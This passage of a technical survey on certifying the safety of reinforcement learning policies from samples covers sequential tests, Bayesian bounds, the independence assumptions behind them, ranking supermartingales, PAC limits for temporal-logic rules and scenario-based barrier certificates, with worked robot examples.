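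Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Five of eight tools used a sound method when the user fixed the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the tool determined the number.

### Stopping early

The zero-violation and Clopper-Pearson guarantees assume that the verifier fixes N before looking at the results. A verifier who wants to certify p ≤ 0.01 breaks this assumption if they plan 299 runs, see one violation, and extend the test to 473 runs, where one violation is allowed. They break it again if they see a second violation and extend the test to 628 runs, where two are allowed.

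Using these plans in turn does not give 95% confidence, even though each plan does on its own. Consider a policy with a violation probability just above 0.01. It has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 runs, a 2.6% chance of failing there but passing at 473, and a 1.8% chance of failing at both but passing at 628. Its total chance of passing is therefore over 9%, and more extensions would raise it further.

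Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, for some true probabilities, a verifier who recomputes the standard fixed-sample interval after every run indefinitely will, with probability one, eventually see an interval that excludes the truth. They report that most earlier work on learning unknown decision processes from samples reuses the full error probability δ at every check, which invalidates the proofs.

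Budde and colleagues show that coverage can also fall below the stated level when the verifier stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, even though the verifier isn't looking for a particular answer. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrowest when the sample contains very few violations or very many. For a policy with a small p, the rule is therefore more likely to stop on a sample with unusually few violations.

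A simple fix is to decide on the checks in advance and divide δ among them. With three checks at δ/3 each, the policy needs 408 safe runs to pass the first check, instead of 299. Confidence sequences, which are valid at every sample size simultaneously, are less conservative than dividing δ this way.

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed to stop sampling early. Younes and Simmons (2002) applied it to verification in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* and stressed that the procedure requires only sample paths and no particular model of the system.

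The user picks two values of the violation probability p, one clearly acceptable and one clearly not, such as 0.001 and 0.01. After each run, the verifier updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p = 0.01 divided by their probability if p = 0.001. A violation multiplies the ratio by 0.01/0.001, or 10, and a safe run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. With both error probabilities set to 5%, the verifier accepts the policy when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19.

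A policy with no violations passes after 326 runs, and each violation increases the number of runs needed to pass by about 254. The test rejects a policy that has two violations within the first 185 runs. The slipping robot has an 86% chance of being rejected by then. A policy with p = 0.001 passes at least about 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the fixed test of 299 runs.

Early stopping does no harm here because of how the ratio behaves when the policy is bad. Turn the ratio upside down and suppose that p really is 0.01. A safe run then multiplies the inverted ratio by 0.999/0.99 and a violation multiplies it by 0.1, so the average multiplier is

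$$0.99\times\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.01\times 0.1 = 1$$

The inverted ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. Wald's threshold of 19 is a slight approximation, so a verifier who wants a strict 5% can use 20, which takes six more runs if the policy has no violations.

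The test gives a verdict rather than an interval, and either verdict is possible if the policy's true value lies between the two chosen values. Younes and Simmons call this range the indifference region. The test takes longest there, so a verifier who can only do a limited number of runs needs a version that caps them. Snyder and colleagues built a capped version for comparing two robot policies, and it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential comparisons of robot policies took much less testing than comparisons using fixed batches.

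All of this requires being able to produce more runs. With a fixed log, as *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* points out, a verifier can still draw conclusions but cannot fully control the chance of error. For example, a log of 100 safe runs supports p ≤ 0.01 with only 63% confidence.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian verifier starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of p, called the prior, and updates it after each run. The usual choice is a Beta distribution because the updated distribution is then another Beta. Belzner and Wirsing start from the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s safe runs and v violations, the distribution of p is Beta(v + 1, s + 1), with a density proportional to

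$$p^{v}(1-p)^{s}$$

The verifier then computes how much of the distribution lies below the limit. For 19 falls in 1,000 runs, 95% of the distribution lies below 2.8%, which matches the Clopper-Pearson bound to this precision. The Bayesian bound under a uniform prior always equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a record with one extra safe run, so certifying p ≤ 0.01 takes 298 runs without a violation instead of 299.

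A stronger prior can reduce the number of test runs needed far more. A Beta(1, 1000) prior is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and adding 999 imaginary safe runs. It puts 95% of its weight on failure probabilities below 0.3% before any testing. This might be defensible if the policy is a small revision of one with a long record, but then nearly all the evidence is about the old policy. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no general way to justify a prior for an unknown system.

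The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it gives a 99% probability that the violation probability is above 1%. Belzner and Wirsing's verification loop accepts a policy once the probability that it meets the requirement reaches the chosen confidence, and rejects it once the probability that it fails the requirement reaches the same level. Suppose the requirement is 99% safe runs and the confidence is 95%. After one safe run, the probability that the policy fails the requirement is still 98%, so the loop as printed would reject every policy after its first run. Requiring a minimum number of runs before any rejection would fix this.

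Clopper-Pearson limits the chance of a false bound for any fixed p, whereas the Bayesian figure is a probability about p itself and is reliable only if the prior is. If the prior is right, the verifier can stop at any time without distorting that probability. But for a particular policy just over the limit, repeated checking raises the chance of a false pass, much as it does with repeated fixed-sample tests.

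### What has to be true of the runs

The formulas require independent runs, correct labels, test conditions that match deployment, and a fixed policy chosen without looking at the test runs. Any of these requirements can fail without a sign of it in the record of violations.

Independence fails when something carries over from one run to the next, such as a warm motor, a worn foot or a simulator that restarts with the same random seed. *CORE-RL* avoids this by drawing a fresh starting state and fresh noise for every episode. Reusing the same setting also breaks independence, though less obviously. Suppose one floor in ten is wet, and the robot falls in 20% of runs on wet floors and never on dry ones, so its overall violation probability is 2%. A verifier who picks ten floors at random and does 100 runs on each has a 35% chance of picking only dry floors. All 1,000 runs will then be safe,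 and the calculation will give a false bound of 0.3%. The chance of error is therefore at least 35% instead of the intended 5%.

Using a new floor for every run would solve the problem. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the same difficulty for policies that face many tasks, where repeated runs within one task are not independent evidence about the next task. Their method bounds performance on each sampled task separately, then bounds the fraction of new tasks on which the policy would meet a required level.

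The policy must also stay fixed during and after testing. If it keeps learning in use, or its software keeps adjusting how it scales the sensor readings, it is no longer the policy that the verifier tested. *CORE-RL* is meant for policies that a vendor may supply only through a remote interface. With such an interface, the vendor could replace the network without the verifier noticing, and the earlier runs would provide no evidence about the replacement.

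The bound is guaranteed only if deployment matches the test conditions. The slipping robot's bound of 2.8% fails on a floor that doubles its chance of slipping at each step, where its violation probability is 3.67%. It would also fail on the original floor if one run in five began with the robot already slipping, which would raise the violation probability to about 3.8%. More runs under the old conditions wouldn't help, since they would only bring the bound closer to 1.87%. Schnitzer and colleagues leave this kind of shift, from simulated tasks to real ones, to future work.

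Wrong labels matter most when they hide violations, because false alarms only make the upper bound too high. If a fall detector misses up to one fall in ten, the recorded rate may be as low as 90% of the true rate, so the verifier has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it from 2.8% to 3.1%. Younes and Simmons derive a version of the sequential test that allows for both kinds of error when their rates have known limits.

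Runs that end early cause a similar problem. If the verifier stopped the robot after 10 steps instead of 20, it would measure a violation probability of 0.89% instead of 1.87%. A policy can also avoid violations by ending its own episodes quickly. *CORE-RL* therefore counts a run as a failure if it breaks the safety limit or does not achieve its goal. Ending an episode before reaching the goal then counts as a failure, but the resulting bound covers unsuccessful runs as well as unsafe ones.

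Using the same runs to choose among many policies and to verify the chosen one breaks the guarantee, even if every run is sound. Suppose a team has 20 candidate policies, each with a violation probability just over 0.01, and tests each one for 299 runs. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and the team deploys it. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this because of Boole's inequality (the union bound), but it raises the requirement to 597 runs per policy.

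Choosing the policy on one set of runs and testing only the winner on a fresh set usually takes fewer runs, and the test again needs 299. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this approach. Because the optimization data fix the candidate before validation, its validation runs are independent pass-or-fail trials, and the only remaining correction is for the number of safety constraints. Ranking several policies while also stopping early requires a correction for each, and *AnyRank* (2026) combines the two in one procedure. A correction is also needed when a verifier fits the parameters of a safety certificate to the sampled runs, and scenario optimization provides it.

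## What sampling cannot establish without further assumptions

Every bound from independent runs requires labeling each run safe or unsafe. A verifier can label a run of the slipping robot after 20 steps because the rule covers only those 20 steps. If the rule were instead that the robot must never fall, the verifier could never label a run safe, because a robot that is still up after any number of steps might fall on the next one.

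### Rules with and without a time limit

Suppose one robot cannot fall and another falls with probability one in a billion at each step. Over 20 steps, the second robot falls with probability of about 0.00000002, so it hardly matters if a verifier treats the two as equally safe. With no time limit, the probability of falling is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second. Yet in 1,000 runs of 20 steps, there is a 99.998% chance that neither robot falls, which would leave their records identical. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite series of tails is enough to tell which.

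Sampling can still give one-sided bounds. A fall within 20 steps also violates the rule against ever falling, so 19 falls in 1,000 runs show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of ever falling is at least 1.2%. For goals, a lower bound counts in the policy's favor. If a robot reaches its charging dock within 600 steps in all of 299 runs, the probability that it ever reaches the dock is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. But these runs can't show that the probability is exactly 1, and a robot that hasn't docked by step 600 may or may not dock later.

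A designer could set the time limit to the machine's service life. A robot that takes one step per second for ten years takes about 315 million steps, which is finite, so the theory of independent runs applies. But the 299 clean runs needed for a 1% limit would take 2,990 robot-years. Drawing conclusions about very long runs from short ones requires a different kind of argument.

### Ranking supermartingales

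Akshay and colleagues consider the claim that a fixed policy reaches a target set of states with probability 1, which they call almost-sure reachability. A certificate for this claim is a ranking supermartingale, a function V that gives every state a non-negative rank. Outside the target, the rank must fall on average by at least some fixed amount c > 0 at every step:

$$V(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s)\,V(s') + c$$

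Suppose a robot looking for its dock finds it with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise keeps looking. Give "looking" a rank of 10 and "docked" a rank of 0. The average rank after one step is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the rank falls by 1 on average.

The proof that such a function guarantees reaching the target uses the same fact about gamblers as Wald's sequential test. The current rank plus c for every step so far gives a total that starts at V(s), is never negative and does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V(s)/λ. In a run that never reaches the target, the total eventually passes every level. The probability of such a run is therefore at most V(s)/λ for every λ, so it must be 0.

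In a finite model, the converse also holds. If the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, the expected number of steps to the target is a valid rank, with an average decrease of exactly 1. This condition includes states that the policy never visits, so if the model contains a "fallen" state with no way out, no ranking supermartingale exists, even for a policy that never falls.

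A verifier with the transition probabilities can check a certificate by computing one weighted average per state, but a verifier with only samples has to estimate those averages.

### Missing a rare transition

Akshay and colleagues show that this can fail in a model with three states, called here start, waiting and goal. A run moves from start to waiting with probability 1 − p. From waiting, it moves to the goal with probability r at each step and otherwise stays where it is. If r is above 0, every run eventually reaches the goal. If r is 0, a run that enters the waiting state stays there forever.

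Until a sample contains the transition from waiting to the goal, the data look exactly as they would if r were 0. The chance that N sampled transitions miss it is at least (1 − p)(1 − r)^(N−1), since the run may move to waiting at once and stay there. To bring this chance down to δ, the learner needs

$$N \ge 1+\frac{\ln\!\left(\delta/(1-p)\right)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

The table shows the result when every run goes straight to the waiting state (p = 0).

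| Probability r of the transition | Samples at δ = 0.05 | Samples at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 6,906 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

These numbers are almost the same as those for the zero-violation bound because the formulas are almost the same. For that bound, the verifier chose the limit ε and could calculate the number of runs from it. Here the number of runs depends on r, which the environment determines and the verifier doesn't know.

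A guarantee in the usual PAC form would need a sample budget that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and δ. Take a budget of a million samples for three states, one action and δ = 0.05. If the rare transition out of the waiting state has probability r of one in ten million, a million samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Any other budget also fails if r is small enough. Being able to sample from any chosen state doesn't help, because a verifier who starts in the waiting state still has to see the rare transition.

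Checking a proposed certificate is no easier. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 for start, waiting and goal are valid if r is above 0 and invalid if r is 0. A verifier that correctly rejects them when r is 0 will also nearly always reject them when r is tiny, because it receives the same data.

The argument about learning has a gap, though. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 are valid for every positive r, since the definition accepts any positive decrease. A learner could output them without sampling and be right whenever a certificate exists. The lower bound on N therefore applies only to learners that must also withhold a certificate when none exists, which is a reasonable requirement because a certificate that is output in either case is not evidence.

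The impossibility result holds even without that demand. Suppose there are two waiting states, A and B. In the first environment, A leads to B and B leads to the goal. In the second, B leads to A and A leads to the goal. All of these transitions are rare. A valid certificate must rank A above B in the first environment and B above A in the second, but a learner that has seen none of these transitions can't tell which environment it is in.

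### Which temporal-logic rules a learner can handle

Rare transitions also limit what reinforcement learning can guarantee. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses rules about whole runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learner can find, with a PAC guarantee, a policy whose probability of satisfying an LTL rule is close to the highest possible exactly when the rule is finitary. A rule is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it.

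| Rule | What a finite part of a run can show | PAC-learnable without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fall in the first 20 steps | Satisfaction or violation | Yes |
| Reach the dock within 600 steps | Satisfaction or violation | Yes |
| Never fall | Violation only | No |
| Eventually reach the dock | Satisfaction only | No |
| Eventually stay upright for good | Neither | No |

Without further assumptions, sampling cannot establish how well a policy performs on several standard reinforcement learning tasks when they are written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Yang and colleagues give the examples of balancing a pole on a cart ("always up") and driving a car up a hill ("eventually at the goal").

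Two environments illustrate the result. In each, an agent has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. In both, the agent otherwise stays where it is. The chance of seeing any informative transition in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.000001 and N = 100,000, this is 9.5%. The rest of the time the agent can only guess, so it picks the right action with a probability of at most about 55%, even though repeating the right action would eventually reach the goal with certainty.

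At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that some LTL rules have no PAC learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it identifies all such rules. Both results are about finding a good policy, not verifying a given one.

Some objectives outside LTL are also PAC-learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states a wider positive result in its title. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough initial part of the run determines its value to within any chosen error. Discounted cost is an example. If each step's cost is at most 1 and the cost at step t is multiplied by 0.99^t, everything after step 1,000 adds less than 0.005 to the total. This is a drawback for safety, because a fall with cost 1 at step 1,000 adds only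 about 0.00004.

The same work reviews several popular methods that turn an LTL rule into rewards with adjustable parameters. The best policy for those rewards is also best for the rule only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The most common remedy is to assume a known lower bound p_min > 0 on the probability of every possible transition. If a state has an exit, n samples from that state all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses this to decide when a simulated run is permanently stuck. If p_min is 0.01, the verifier needs 917 samples from a state to be 99.99% sure that it has no unseen exit. It needs 9,206 if p_min is 0.001 and about 9.2 million if p_min is one in a million.

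The number of runs needed grows much faster when the goal is several steps away. If the shortest path has D steps, Akshay and colleagues guarantee only that a run follows it with probability at least p_min^D. The table shows how many D-step runs are enough to see the goal at least once with 95% confidence.

| p_min | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 29,956 | about 3 million |
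| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 3 million | about 3 billion |

These are worst-case figures, and most environments have more than one path to the goal. But the environment is unknown, so a guarantee fixed in advance has to be based on these figures.

Some users can know p_min, a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, without sampling. Ashok and colleagues point out that chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and that a user can read p_min off a model written for the model checker PRISM without building all its states. The programmer of a simulator that draws its random events from short lists could also work it out. I can see no comparable way for a test engineer to find p_min for a physical robot, where a motor may seize once in a billion steps. If the states are continuous and the transitions are noisy, any particular next state usually has probability 0, so p_min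 makes sense only after the verifier has grouped the states into regions.

If the assumed value of p_min is too high, the guarantee is invalid, and the data may not show the error. Suppose a verifier assumes that p_min is 0.001, takes 9,206 samples from a state and sees no exit. If the state has an exit with probability 0.00001, the verifier had a 91% chance of missing it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) avoids the need to know p_min by working in stages, each with a smaller guess of its value. The guess eventually falls below the true value, and every later stage has a PAC guarantee. However, the user never learns whether the current stage has that guarantee.

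Another remedy is to know which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are unknown. In a finite model, this is enough to determine without sampling whether a fixed policy reaches the target with probability 1. It does so from every state exactly when every state has some path to the target under that policy. Estimating probabilities between 0 and 1 still requires sampling, and rare transitions still make it slow, but the verifier can tell from the data when the estimate is precise enough to stop.

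A third option is to assume that danger appears within a known number of steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains policies with a safety mechanism that replaces risky actions. It assumes a horizon H* such that whenever the probability of eventually becoming unsafe reaches a threshold, the probability of becoming unsafe within H* steps reaches it too. Their example is a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, and so must hit it within a bounded time.

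The slipping robot is certain to fall eventually, and its risk of falling passes 5% after 53 steps. If slips were a hundred times rarer, that would take about 5,100 steps. A suitable horizon exists in both cases, but its length depends on transition probabilities that the verifier doesn't know. The guarantee for the model-based version of *RECREG* also requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows with (H*/ε′)², where H* is the horizon and ε′ is the margin for error. With H* = 53 and ε′ = 0.01, this factor alone is about 28 million. The model-free version is proven to converge, but there is no bound on how many visits it needs before a user can rely on it.

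### Estimating the model with intervals

A verifier who can count transitions usually computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, then finds the lowest and highest violation probabilities among all models that fit the intervals. If every interval contains the true value, the true violation probability lies between these two.

Suppose a verifier takes 1,000 one-step samples from the slipping robot's steady state and sees 10 slips, then takes 1,000 from its slipping state and sees 100 falls. The Clopper-Pearson upper bounds, at 97.5% confidence each, are 1.83% for a slip and 12.03% for a fall. With these values, the backward recursion gives a violation probability of at most 4.0% over 20 steps, with 95% confidence overall. If the same 2,000 steps were used for 100 whole runs and two ended in a fall, the direct bound would be 6.2%. The estimated model also gives bounds for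 other horizons and starting states. With no time limit, the verifier solves a set of equations instead of waiting for a run to end.

This calculation assumes that the verifier knows a steady robot can't fall without slipping first. Without that knowledge, 1,000 samples with no direct fall are still consistent with a 0.37% chance of a direct fall at each step, which by itself would give a 7% risk over 20 steps. A known p_min of 0.01 would almost completely rule out a direct fall, since a transition with at least that probability would be absent from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000.

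Ashok and colleagues made this approach practical in 2019 for rules without a time limit. An earlier model-free method also had a PAC guarantee, but for a consensus protocol with only 272 states, it needed about 10³³⁸ steps before it could update a single value. The new method could start updating after a handful of samples. In one example, five samples from a state, four of which led to a dead end, lowered the upper bound on the probability of success from 1 to 0.68.

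The algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks. Given only p_min, it narrowed the interval for the answer to less than 0.1 on six benchmarks and made no progress on five. When also given the number of successors for each action, it narrowed the interval to less than 0.01 on 15 of the 16. On a wireless network model with 2,954 states, both versions explored every state. The version with successor counts found the exact answer, while the other ended with an interval of width 0.87. Most of the difficulty there was in ruling out transitions that did not exist.

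In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples further. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson intervals cut the worst-case requirement by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.44. Avoiding unnecessary estimates cut the number much more. For example, if an action has two possible outcomes, one estimate gives both probabilities, and a verifier can skip any part of the model from which the outcome is already certain. On nine benchmarks, all the improvements together matched the old method's precision with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. In the best case, the new method needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. But some of the intervals were still too wide to be useful. On another network model, the new method used 14 times fewer samples but produced an interval of width 0.91.

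Both methods alternate between collecting samples and solving the model, which raises the problem of repeated checks. Kueffner and colleagues address this problem with confidence sequences. Their method keeps a running likelihood ratio for each possible value q of a transition probability. Before each sample, the method uses the data so far to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the sample, it multiplies the ratio by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, the ratio has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, for the same reason as in Wald's test. The method discards every q whose ratio goes above 1/δ. The remaining values form an interval that is valid after every sample, so the verifier can stop at any time.

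The best version applies the same test to all the outcomes of an action at once. On average, it needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method on each benchmark, while the 2019 method needed 50 times as many. Better intervals account for only part of this gain. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and a similar schedule for dividing δ, the average was 19 times the best when sampling and solving alternated in separate phases, and 1.6 times when the solver updated its bounds during sampling. The experiments assumed that the set of possible transitions is known. Otherwise, the method must first use part of δ to identify them, which again requires p_min.

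All three works are about finding the best result any policy could achieve. Verifying a fixed policy is the easier case in which each state has only one action, so their sample counts do not directly indicate how many samples it needs.

Unlike labelling whole runs, the model-based method takes more work as the system grows, because the verifier has to recognise each state, count its transitions and give each one a share of δ. Ashok and colleagues note that memory can grow with the square of the number of states, unless each action has only a few outcomes. Labelling whole runs is therefore often the better choice for a rule with a time limit, and it is the only one of the two methods that is model-free in the strict sense.

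### Certificates from an estimated model

Akshay and colleagues obtain a ranking supermartingale from an estimated model. The rank of a state is the expected number of steps to the target on that model, so it falls by exactly 1 per step on average there. Let B be the largest rank and η the sum of the errors in all the estimated transition probabilities. The average next rank in the real environment differs from the estimate by at most Bη, so the ranking supermartingale is also valid in the real environment if Bη is less than 1.

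A known p_min limits how large B can be, and so determines how accurate the model must be. For p_min = 0.1 and a target at most three steps away, the proof requires a total error below about 0.00002. For a target ten steps away, it requires about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which no realistic amount of sampling could achieve. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this exponential growth is necessary.

A verifier that can sample from any state can show that a policy reaches its target with probability 1 without knowing the exact transition probabilities. Suppose p_min, a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, is 0.1 and every state is at most two steps from the target. The target has rank 0, states one step away have rank 100, and states two steps away have rank 110. From one step away, the average next rank is at most 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 110 = 99. From two steps away, it is at most 0.1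 × 100 + 0.9 × 110 = 109. The rank therefore falls by at least 1 on average from either distance. Similar ranks exist for any distance, so the verifier only needs to observe one transition towards the target from each state. For 100 states, 73 samples per state are enough for 95% confidence, however long the paths are.

This shortcut is much less useful to a verifier who can only start runs from the initial state. If each step forward has probability 0.1 and the system otherwise returns to the start, reaching a state ten steps away takes around ten billion steps on average.

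Akshay and colleagues also tested how often their condition fails for valid certificates. They computed the ranks on seven models, changed the transition probabilities slightly to represent the real environment, and calculated the true average decrease in every state.

| Model | Largest rank B | 1 − Bη (must be positive) | Smallest true decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states without loops | 3.1 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
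| Grid | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Cycle, steps of probability 0.1 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Cycle, one step of probability 0.01 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, all steps of probability 0.01 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate was valid in all seven environments, but the condition failed in the three with the rarest transitions. The condition is strict because it multiplies the largest rank of any state by the total error. In the 100-state model, some ranks are in the thousands, but an error that shifts probability between two states of similar rank hardly changes the average rank.

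These results provide little evidence about certificates learned from real samples, because the experiments involved no sampling and changed the probabilities only slightly. With too few samples, an estimated model may lack a rare transition. If that transition is the only way to the target, the expected number of steps in the estimated model is infinite and there is no certificate to test. In practice, a verifier also can't calculate the true decrease, because that requires the true probabilities.

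The verifier can check each state against its own confidence interval. If the robot looking for its dock finds it in 100 of 1,000 samples, the probability of finding it is at least 0.082 with 97.5% confidence. If "looking" has rank 10, the average decrease in rank is then at least 0.82, so the certificate holds at that confidence without any bound on errors elsewhere in the model.

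## Safety certificates fitted to sampled data

Labelling whole runs gives a single failure rate, which does not show how the risk differs from state to state. A safety certificate is a function that marks the states from which the policy is probably safe. An operator can use it to stop the machine when it leaves the marked region, and an engineer can use it to see where the policy needs more training.

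### Barrier certificates

The usual kind is the barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number. In its strict form it must meet three conditions:

1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where B is at least 0, every possible next state also has B at least 0.

The states with B ≥ 0 form the barrier region. A run that starts in this region never leaves it, and the region contains no unsafe states, so the policy is safe for runs of any length. All three conditions are needed. For example, a function equal to 1 everywhere meets the first and third but does not show that the policy is safe.

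The slipping robot has no strict barrier certificate. It starts steady, a steady robot can slip and a slipping robot can fall, so the third condition would put all three states in the region. A stochastic barrier certificate allows for some risk. In the version that Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use, a function h is at least 0 in safe states and at least 1 in unsafe ones, and it rises by at most λ per step on average:

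$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h(s') \le h(s)+\lambda$$

The chance of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most h(s) + λH, by the same argument about a gambler's money that supports Wald's test. For the robot, let h be 0 when it is steady, 0.099 when it is slipping and 1 when it has fallen, with λ = 0.00099. From the steady state, the average next value of h is 0.01 × 0.099, which equals λ. From the slipping state, it is 0.1, which equals 0.099 + λ after rounding. The certificate therefore bounds the 20-step risk at 1.98% from steady and 11.9% from slipping, close to the exact 1.87% and 11.6%.

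Checking these averages requires knowing the transition probabilities, as it does for a ranking supermartingale. A model-free verifier must instead fit the certificate to samples and bound the probability that it fails on a new sample.

### The scenario approach

A chance-constrained program is the problem of finding the parameters that optimize an objective, subject to a constraint that a random trajectory satisfies with probability at least 1 − ε. Solving it exactly requires knowing the distribution of trajectories. The scenario approach instead samples N trajectories, imposes one ordinary constraint for each, and solves the resulting program.

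Suppose the robot has a sensor for how far it leans. The verifier wants the smallest limit c that new runs will rarely exceed. With N sampled runs, the program is

$$\text{minimize } c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{peak lean of run } i \le c,\quad i=1,\dots,N$$

and its solution is the largest lean in any run. If that is 12 degrees and the robot can always recover from 25, then leans of up to 12 degrees form a region in which most runs stay.

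Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, state the theorem that says how many runs will stay there, which comes from a 2011 paper by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti. Let m be the number of fitted parameters and k the number of sampled constraints that the verifier discards because they are too restrictive. With confidence 1 − δ, a new sample violates the solution with probability at most ε if

$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

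With one parameter, this condition reduces to the zero-violation bound, (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, if no samples are discarded, and to the Clopper-Pearson bound for k violations if k samples are discarded. Each additional parameter or discarded sample raises ε. The table gives the smallest ε the theorem allows for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001.

| Fitted parameters | Nothing discarded | 10 samples discarded |
|---|---|---|
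| 1 | 0.69% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.92% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 33 | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The lean limit shows why each added parameter weakens the guarantee. Only the run with the largest lean determines c, so the other 999 work like independent tests that the limit passed. In a convex program with m parameters, at most m samples determine the solution, and the rest serve as tests. Discarding samples weakens the guarantee by more than the fraction discarded, because the verifier picks the most inconvenient samples after seeing them all. The factor in front of the sum accounts for that choice.

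The theorem requires independent samples from the distribution that the policy will face in use, as do bounds from labelled runs. Each sampled constraint must be convex in the parameters, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. The program must also have a unique best solution, if necessary after applying a tie-breaking rule, and the verifier must find it.

Without convexity, the number of parameters does not limit how many samples the solution can depend on. An extremely flexible certificate could mark exactly the sampled states. It would satisfy every sampled constraint but, if states are continuous, fail on almost every new run.

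A verifier can avoid these conditions by fitting the certificate by any method and then testing it on fresh runs. If 500 runs go to fitting and 500 to testing, and the finished certificate passes every test, the bound is 1.4% at δ = 0.001, however many parameters it has. Fitting to all 1,000 runs gives a much worse bound of 5.3% for a certificate with 33 parameters, and about the same bound for one with five. In *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verifying Safety-Critical Systems*, Akella and Ames also start from an already proposed barrier function, evaluate it on sampled trajectories, and solve a randomized linear program to get a probabilistic statement about whether the function stays positive.

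### PAS: a barrier for a reinforcement learning policy

*Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) computes barrier certificates with a PAC guarantee by solving a linear program on independently sampled states. Singh and Easwaran applied this idea to reinforcement learning policies in a method called "probably approximate safety" (PAS). PAS doesn't require the transition probabilities or a list of unsafe states, only a simulator that reports a cost at each step.

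The method runs the policy N times and adds up the cost of each run, discounting later steps. It removes the k runs whose total cost exceeds a threshold. It then fits a linear barrier, B(s) = w·s + b, to the remaining runs, starting from a region that holds just the initial states. Each iteration finds the next state with the lowest barrier score among recorded transitions that begin inside the region, and adjusts w and b to raise that score. Finally, the method reports a lower bound on the probability that a run stays within the cost threshold.

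Singh and Easwaran tested two policies on each of three simulated tasks, one trained briefly and one trained for three to five times as long. They used 10,000 runs and δ = 0.00001. The table shows the results at a cost threshold of 20.

| Task | Training | Lower bound on safe probability | Recorded states in the region that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Brief | 0.333 | 54,641 |
| Navigation | Longer | 0.997 | 2,431 |
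| Mountain car | Brief | 0.303 | 11,218 |
| Mountain car | Longer | 0.824 | 9,433 |
| Cart-pole | Brief | 0.141 | 16,287 |
| Cart-pole | Longer | 0.984 | 783 |

The bound separates the better policies from the worse ones. But even the best barrier region contains thousands of unsafe states, so an operator can't assume that a state inside it is safe. One reason is that the threshold allows some unsafe steps. In the navigation task, each unsafe step carries a penalty of 10, and a run can spend two steps in the forbidden area and still count as safe.

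### Two barriers in a latent space

Prashant and Easwaran's 2026 method builds on PAS by adding a second barrier. It uses the gap between the two barriers to decide what to train the policy on next.

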